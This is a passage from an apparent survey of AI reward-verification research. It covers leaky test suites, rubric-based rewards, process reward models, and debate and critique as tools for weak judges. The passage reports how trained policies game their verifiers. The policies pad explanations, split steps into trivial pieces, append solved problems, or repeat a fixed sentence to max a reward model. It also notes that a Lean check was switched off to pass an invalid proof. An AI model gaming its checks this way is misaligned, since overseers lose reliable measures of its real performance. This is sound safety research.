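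A higher score after RLVR doesn't prove that the reward was informative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards could greatly improve results on MATH-500, a set of math problems. The cause was a bias in clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the policy. Plesner and colleagues note that the finding concerned Qwen models, and that Zhu and Kang disputed the broader idea that noisy rewards are harmless. An experiment on verifier errors therefore needs a second policy trained the same way with a better verifier, as in Zhang's and Helff's studies. Any gain from the algorithm itself should then appear in both policies.

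### What separates the cases

| Study | Errors in the verifier | Size of policy | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random, drawn afresh each time | 8 billion | About 260 | Little loss with up to 20% noise |
| Zhang | Persistent, specific to each exercise | 1 to 1.5 billion | 400 to 800 | False positives don't grow |
| Helff and colleagues | Persistent, one trick for all puzzles | 7 billion | About 500 | Exploitation grows from step 250 |
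| Egashira and colleagues | Persistent, one trick for all problems | 1.7 and 7 billion | 500 | Accuracy levels off or collapses |
| Li and colleagues | Persistent, shared by few or many problems | 0.0001 billion | 400 | Widely shared errors grow most |

A policy can learn to exploit a checker's errors only if they persist, because it can't learn a trick that works only by chance. Persistent errors don't always lead to exploitation, though. Zhang's weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, and the policy still didn't produce more of them.

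Model size and training length probably matter too, but they don't explain the whole difference. Egashira's smaller model was about the size of Zhang's main model and exploited its checker within 50 steps. Helff's policy began to use its shortcut at step 250, well within the length of Zhang's runs. The clearest remaining difference is whether an exploit works across problems. A list of train names or a magic word works on every problem, while a bug that happens to pass three tests in one exercise is useless in the next. Nobody has yet varied this property alone in a full-sized language model.

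Zhang's result is therefore weak evidence about large coding agents, which can look for tricks that work on many tasks, such as changing the test files or finding the answer elsewhere on the computer. A small model has little opportunity to do either on MBPP exercises.

### Repairing the checks

A better verifier can remove a known loophole, as renaming the trains did. Writing one is harder when correct behaviour has no simple definition. Rajan asked a language model to write additional tests to block the exploits found in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 62% rejected the official fix. In another run, an AI judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

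Rajan later got better results by running each test and keeping it only if the official fix passed and the wrong patch failed. This produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set, which block wrong patches that someone has already found. Engineers had spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro V2, another coding benchmark, and Rajan still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Repair also depends on someone noticing that a program is wrong. In a separate experiment, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, to judge programs by reading them. Given one right program and one false positive from the small policies, it rated the right one higher about 89% of the time. For programs it had written itself, the figure was 62%, and guessing would give 50%. A second large model did about equally badly on those programs, so they may simply have been harder to judge. If that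 holds more widely, stronger policies will produce errors that any available reviewer will find harder to catch.

Proof checkers avoid much of this problem. Software such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so incomplete tests can't cause a false positive. Someone still has to state the claim correctly in formal language, and the program around the checker has to be secure. In an audit of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer, Rajan found a way to get an invalid Lean proof accepted by adding a command that switched off the central check. The task was one of only two out of 62 that could be exploited, and the attacker had to read the verifier first.

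### The case against a lasting fix

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argue that no fixed reward will stay effective as coding agents become more capable. They think that checking a solution is now harder than producing one for complex software, the reverse of the usual assumption, because agents can readily produce large programs that nobody can reliably check. A good verifier needs to be efficient enough to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust to a policy that optimises against it. The team regard achieving all three together as the central difficulty.

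The researchers studied four kinds of verifier: tests for general coding, rubrics for web interfaces, feedback from users, and an AI agent that checks long tasks. Careful verifier design suppressed reward hacking and improved results, so they don't regard verification as hopeless. They conclude that developers must keep improving the verifier along with the policy.

Rajan's audit supports this for ordinary test suites. The tests resisted gaming by one model on most tasks, but a stronger model gamed the same tests on more than half. The argument is weaker where a check covers everything that matters. An exact comparison of numbers or a sound proof checker stays just as accurate when the policy improves. Most software has no complete check, because tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive.

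Developers of large systems already repair verifiers during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which developers audited the training tasks beforehand but still made 305 fixes across 114 task collections as the policies improved. Some fixes corrected tasks that nobody could solve as written. Others closed leaks. For example, one collection's feedback revealed the names of hidden tests, and another collection left the official solution in the project's version history.

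## Training experiments with rubrics and step-by-step feedback

No test suite can decide whether medical advice is sound or whether an explanation of a research field covers what matters. For such tasks, instead of giving one overall grade, developers can grade a response on each criterion in a rubric or, with process supervision, grade each step. These narrower questions are easier to answer correctly, and a trick that works on one may fail on the next. But a policy can also learn to exploit each added judgment.

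The experiments mostly compare one rubric or judge with another, or step-level rewards with checks of the final answer. Their baselines don't include a reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiments show how policies exploit these rewards but not whether policies exploit them less than they exploit the reward model in RLHF.

### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a rubric becomes a reward. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A language model acts as the verifier and sets g to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

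R = [sum of w·g over positive weights + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights] / sum of all |w|

Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller has three criteria: the answer states the maximum dose (weight 5), explains when to see a doctor (3), and recommends mixing the drug with alcohol (−2). An answer that states the dose, doesn't explain when to see a doctor, and doesn't recommend alcohol earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the verifier wrongly credits the second criterion, the reward rises to 1.0, the same as for a perfect answer. An empty answer would earn 0.2 for not recommending alcohol.

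### Errors in applying the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of three more capable models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts using the same rubrics.

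To measure reward hacking, the team looked at criteria that the training verifier accepted at one check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly accepts criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

| Domain | Verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
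|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 83% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | 92% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. The medical policies showed the same pattern on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Exploitation rose about as much in the policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the 7-billion-parameter one.

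Some of the rise may only mean that real improvements were running out, because the rate counts only new credits. On the other hand, a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three panel members reject it, which keeps the estimate low. Each setting had a single run.

The two verifiers differed much less in ordinary accuracy than in how much the policies exploited them. On a separate set of answers, the strong verifier agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did. The weak verifier scored only 4 to 6 points lower on a 100-point measure of agreement.

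### What the verifiers got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe and sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as one listing two symptoms when the rubric required three. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer never stated, such as a warning inferred from the general tone. In the remaining 29%, it accepted the right topic or a related idea in place of the exact claim. For example, one criterion required the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and a verifier might accept any mention of blood changes instead.

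The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. These proportions also barely changed during training, so the policies learned to produce more of the same errors rather than new kinds. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should help with the first kind but not the other two.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a judge's errors a policy is likely to learn to exploit first. The researchers planted known biases in a rubric reward by adding 0.5 to an ordinary AI judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with each bias on each of two sets of prompts, and the policy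 exploited the bias in six of the eight cases.

Exploitation generally began earlier when the feature rewarded by the planted bias was more common in good answers at the start of training. On instruction-following prompts, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely to be good, and exploitation began around step 116. Self-praise was more common in poor answers and wasn't exploited until around step 478. This fits Moya and colleagues' analysis, in which false positives spread when they share the features that distinguish right answers from rejected ones. A bias that takes longer to exploit can still do serious damage. On HealthBench, training with the self-praise bias lowered the policy's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

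### A signal for when to stop

Asking three frontier models to regrade every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a stopping signal that needs only the policy itself, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how probable the same answers are when the policy doesn't see the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

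If a typical token has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write if it could read it.

In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak verifier it did not show that the policy had stopped improving. Still, the practical benefit of using the gap to decide when to stop was small. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping by the training reward left the panel reward at most 1.8 points below its peak on a 100-point scale, and stopping by the gap left it at most 0.13 points below.

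The signal works because policies follow a rubric well when they can read it. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when the policy's instructions included the rubric. Without the rubric in its instructions, the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above about 0.38. But the gap can't be used to find faults in the rubric, because its target answers were written to satisfy that rubric.

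### Gaps in the rubric

Such faults turned out to matter even with the strong verifier. When the panel used the rubric to compare answers from the trained medical policy with those from the untrained one, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated both policies on a scale from 1 to 7:

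| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only about 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance is hard to avoid, because it is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. The policy met more of the criteria about content but did slightly worse on the others.

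The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the team didn't rebalance the rubrics and retrain. The judges working without a rubric were also told to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which favoured the untrained policy's style. No people rated overall quality. Still, better verification clearly helped. In both domains, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong verifier as with the weak one.

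### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find and fix gaps in a rubric before training begins. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses reward and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

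The repaired rubrics picked the preferred answer from a pair with 77.1% accuracy, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing concrete bad answers. The repaired rubrics had hardly more criteria than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria.

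Besides testing accuracy on existing answers, the researchers used the rubrics to train three small policies and evaluated each on five measures. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-corrected win rate was 33.6% with repaired rubrics and 30.2% with directly written ones. Since reward hacking often produces longer answers, the length-corrected results are indirect evidence that the policies exploited the repaired rubrics less. The method requires each criterion to check only one thing, but it doesn't correct a verifier that misreads a sound criterion.

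### Changing the criteria during training

Rubric dropout keeps the criteria unchanged but leaves a random subset of them out of the reward at each training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A policy can satisfy such a criterion everywhere by opening each answer with a tidy list. Li and colleagues found that this kind of widely useful trick was the most likely to spread in training. With dropout, the trick earns reward only on steps that include the criterion. Each step scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

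The team trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge only for evaluation. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The science policy lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropout, which removed about half of the criteria, reduced that loss to 16.4 points. Over steps 400 to 600, the average score with dropout was 7.0 points higher for science and 2.0 points higher for medicine.

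The peaks were about equally high with and without dropout, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain little from dropout. It is more useful to a developer who can't afford the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

Dropping criteria independently works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the reward for layout half the time, and this scored higher at every model size. An opposite approach gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. It ended with a lower average score than no repair (27.0% against 28.2%). Each condition in these comparisons was run only once.

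Developers can also rewrite the rubric as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier methods that compare pairs of answers during training and use the differences to add or revise criteria. An updated rubric can penalise bad behaviour that emerged only after the original was written. Other researchers noticed policies praising their own work to fool the verifier and added criteria against it. Mahmoud and colleagues list updated rubrics as a next step, so their experiments don't show whether updating would close the gap between rubric scores and overall quality.

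### Cheaper judges for rubrics

Strong verifiers reduce exploitation, but using them to check every answer against many criteria is expensive. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to get better judgments from small models by reading their internal states. They gave the model a question, an answer and one criterion, then took its internal representation of the last token. A linear classifier, called a probe, used this representation to predict whether GPT-4o would judge the answer to meet the criterion.

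On science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts scored 0.44 on a measure of agreement with GPT-4o, while a probe on the same model scored 0.84. When Xie and colleagues trained a policy against the probe, the policy's rubric score rose from 0.23 to 0.64. A policy trained against the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.59, and the judging took 10.7 times as long as with the probe.

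The probe made training cheaper, but these scores don't show that the probe is harder to exploit. It is a small reward model fitted to an AI judge's labels, so a policy may learn to exploit its errors.

### Feedback on each step

Process supervision divides the answer into steps, unlike iterated amplification, which divides the question. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) did the early work on process supervision, using mathematics problems. Lightman's team collected PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels on individual steps but covers only about 12,000 problems. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that step-level feedback did better than feedback on the final result. However, earlier researchers mainly used step-level feedback to choose among finished solutions and seldom to train a policy.

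A model that judges steps is called a process reward model. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one possible reward for a step is the logarithm of the model's estimated probability that the step is correct. A step with a 90% chance of being correct earns about −0.11. Five such steps total −0.53 and ten total −1.05, so adding the rewards favours solutions with fewer steps. Averaging them removes that incentive but lets a policy reduce the effect of one bad step by adding many easy ones.

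Both problems appeared when Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy. One of their rewards gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps judged correct and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. A failed solution with one wrong step out of three gets 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.27. If the policy splits the two good steps into 18 trivial ones, the reward rises to 0.4 × 18/19, or 0.38, although the solution is no better. The policy learned to do this. Under another reward, which divided the credit by the number of steps, it learned to put the whole solution into a single step. Before the team restricted the output format, the policy also learned to append a different problem it had already solved, which the reward model graded instead.

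Even so, a policy trained with the team's best process reward model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for RLVR, which checked final answers against an answer key. The reward model wrote out its reasoning about each step and then gave one verdict, which served as the reward. Training the reward model didn't require an answer key either, because its labels came from a majority vote among 16 attempts by another model to check each step.

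The written reasoning seems to have mattered more than the division into steps. In tests on three of the benchmarks, a policy scored 33.5% when trained with a reward model that gave only an overall verdict, 34.0% when the reward model judged each step without written reasoning, and 41.1% when it judged each step with written reasoning.

### When step-level rewards fail completely

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two existing process reward models, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition. With the first, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the second, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright,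 let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because the Qwen model checks for mistakes and the sentence contains none.

To find out how much of the first policy's reward came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward on new problems fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing but didn't come with correct answers.

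The experiment is a severe test because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few good solutions to reinforce. It also shows that a reward model can pass one kind of robustness test and still be exploited in training. Before training any policy, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that raise the score of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens raised the Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the search failed against the Qwen model. In training, however, the policy exploited the Qwen model more completely.

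### An exact reward for reasons

Most of these studies have to use a stronger model's judgments as the ground truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task built so that a program can calculate exactly how good a model's reasons are. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool the agent is trying to use and the user's role. The model being trained has to state the decision and name the features responsible for it. An outcome reward checks only the decision, while a process reward checks the reasons.

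There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a program to work out the decision for every one. It can then find each minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, and from which nothing can be removed. The exact process reward combines precision, the share of named features that belong to some such reason, with recall, the largest share of any one reason that the policy named:

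F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reward also penalizes length and stating the wrong decision. If three features determine the decision and the policy names exactly those three, its reward is 1. If it names eight features, including those three, recall is still 1 but precision is 3/8, so the reward drops to 0.55.

The team then degraded this verifier in seven ways. One version checks only the decision. A sufficiency verifier checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, and a recall-only verifier measures how much of a reason they cover, so neither penalises unnecessary features. A noisy verifier randomly misreads which features the policy named, a coarse one confuses similar features, and an outdated one lacks one of the access rules. In the last version, an AI judge reads the explanation and identifies the features.

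Before training, the researchers estimated each verifier's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations with different exact rewards, with ties counting half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against each verifier for 150 steps. The policy's exact reward on unseen access rules started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

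| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Exact reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 5% of features misread | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% misread | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% misread | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
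| AI judge | 0.09 | 0.865 |

The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. In one run with the sufficiency verifier, the number of named features rose from about five to nearly nine. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result from rewarding a model for reproducing the criticisms that people had made of an answer. When the reward measured only recall, the model wrote far too many criticisms. A reward that also measured precision worked better, but after longer training the model began repeating the same criticism.

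Checking only the decision failed for another reason. The policy's decisions were almost always right from the start, so every answer in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The coarse and outdated verifiers gave some wrong scores but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on that ranking. The AI judge also did no measurable harm, although only one judge was tested, in a single run.

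### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low. They define damage as the exact reward that a policy loses compared with training on the exact verifier, and fit it with a simple formula:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that produce an update. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the policy would lose about 0.22 with an optimistic verifier and about 0.09 with a pessimistic one.

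The difference arises because an optimistic verifier can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, such as naming every feature, and each update then strengthens that habit. A pessimistic verifier gives good explanations too little credit, which wastes part of the training signal but usually doesn't teach the policy any particular bad habit. Egashira and colleagues found the same asymmetry with their arithmetic checker.

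The comparison is of damage per ranking error that reaches an update, not total damage. The noisy verifiers were pessimistic, but at 15% noise the policy did no better with them than with the recall-only verifier, because every training step produced an update. Misreading 15% of the features also affects far more than 15% of explanations. With ten features, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study of school mathematics problems in which randomly rejecting right answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. That study doesn't include the main danger of optimism, because a policy can't learn to trigger random acceptances.

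The team repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several training settings. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per ranking error, with an estimated ratio of 3.2, but the uncertainty range ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier lowered the exact reward in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Their formula is therefore more reliable for identifying dangerous verifiers than for predicting how much harm they will do.

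They also tested the trained policies on access rules adapted from 14 public examples. The policy trained with the sufficiency verifier still named nearly every feature and tied for the lowest precision. Yet it had the highest average F1, because naming nearly every feature happened to score well on those rules.

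## Judging experiments without training: do critics and debates help a weak judge?

Testing a judge by training a policy on its rewards takes a lot of compute. If the policy gets worse, the cause is also unclear, because the judge may have given bad rewards or the policy may have learned badly from good ones. Most experiments on critique and debate therefore don't train a policy. A strong model answers questions whose answers the researchers know, and a weaker judge decides which of its answers are right. The researchers measure whether the judge is more accurate after reading a critique or a debate.

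The judge in these experiments is a person or an AI, not a reward model trained on human preferences. Most experiments measure only accuracy on ordinary answers. A few also select the answers that the judge scores highest, which gives some idea of the judge's robustness.

### What to compare debate with

Sandwiching requires a judge who knows less than the model. Researchers can create this gap by withholding information from the judge, such as a story that only the debaters may read. They can also choose a weaker model or a layperson as the judge, who sees everything the debaters see but may not understand it.

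The apparent benefit of debate depends heavily on the baseline. The simplest baseline is direct answering, where the judge works alone. Another is consultancy, where the judge hears from one model that argues for an answer. Researchers usually assign this consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. If it chooses the right answer 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. Debate can therefore beat ordinary consultancy and still do worse than trusting a consultant that chooses its own answer.

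### Debates about hidden texts

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer these questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with debaters who had read the story and judges who had not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in the consultancies between people occurred because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted.

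Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2024 with language models as debaters, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from the debaters finding evidence, rather than from better checking of that evidence.

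*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate did better than consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer to argue for. But debate did not consistently beat direct answering when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

The judge's own ability also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of judges and debaters in debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Stronger judges did better, but the debaters' strength made little difference. Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes up this idea.

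### Critiques and invented flaws

A critique is simpler than a debate because it is a single message about the answer. According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were also harder to criticise.

Critics also invented flaws, which makes the real flaws they find less useful to the judge. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a critic reports a serious flaw in 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. An answer with a reported flaw is then wrong 73% of the time. If the critic instead reports flaws in 80% of the right answers too, an answer with a reported flaw is no more likely to be wrong than any other, even though the critic still catches as many wrong answers. The judge then has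 to check whether each reported flaw is real.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps when the judge can see both the problem and the answer. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and both then argue their case in two rounds. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, where the proposer argues for the same solution without a critic.

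The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, a dataset with improved tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For each of these two classes,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. A judge that accepts 50 of the 60 right answers and rejects 20 of the 40 wrong ones has an accuracy of 70% and a macro-F1 of 0.67.

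The table gives each judge's macro-F1 when it saw only the solution, when it also read the proposer's defence, and when it read a full debate. The last column, from a review of debate transcripts, gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
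| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 53% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, debate's advantage on the first pairing fell to 7 points because the judge did better in the consultancies. On the programming problems, letting the judge hear a second independent consultant did not close the gap.

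In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, since wrongly accepted answers did the most lasting harm in both Egashira's and Arunkumar's experiments.

Macro-F1 can exaggerate such gains. Of two judges that guess at random, one that accepts half of all answers scores higher than one that accepts 90%. Debate makes judges less inclined to agree with the proposer, which could by itself explain part of the improvement. But plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points on the same three pairings.

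### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the successful pairings from the others. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's statement instead of just summarising what each side said.

Neither condition held in the last two pairings: the critics were no better than the judges at classifying solutions, and the judges did less checking once they had a critique. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancies and 31% of those in debates. Since the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The rule rests on only five pairings, so it is a hypothesis for others to test.

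Every strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, with solution rates of 60% to 74% and checking accuracies of 76% to 91%. This was also true in the two pairings where debate failed, so it doesn't explain why results differed between pairings. A critic's ability to check solutions helps only if it's better than the judge's.

Where debate helped, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals therefore added no benefit, and a single independent critique worked as well with less computation. In an extension to mathematics, full consultancy sometimes hurt the judge's performance more than the critic helped it. With the two gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution.

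It is less clear how much the judges evaluated what the critic said. In the three successful pairings, their scores came within 3 points of the critic's, as one would expect if they mostly adopted its verdicts. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong, although the critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems.

These critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. A judge that relies on a sincere critic's verdict may do well, but a critic with a reason to mislead could exploit that reliance. The results therefore support using a second model to check answers, but provide less evidence about the adversarial game that debate theory assumes.

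### People who already have an opinion

The judges in the 2023 debates about stories began without strong opinions. Michael and colleagues noted that they had not tested debate on people with existing views or confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A person overseeing a capable model may well start out believing the model is right.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found signs that this belief had influenced the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model.

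This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, and the person always knows which questions they can answer. If their knowledge is independent, the person answers 70% of the questions correctly and the model gets 70% of the rest, for a total of 91%. But the person hasn't detected any of the model's errors, so the strategy is useless for overseeing a model on questions the person can't answer.

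In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an artificial language. The participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

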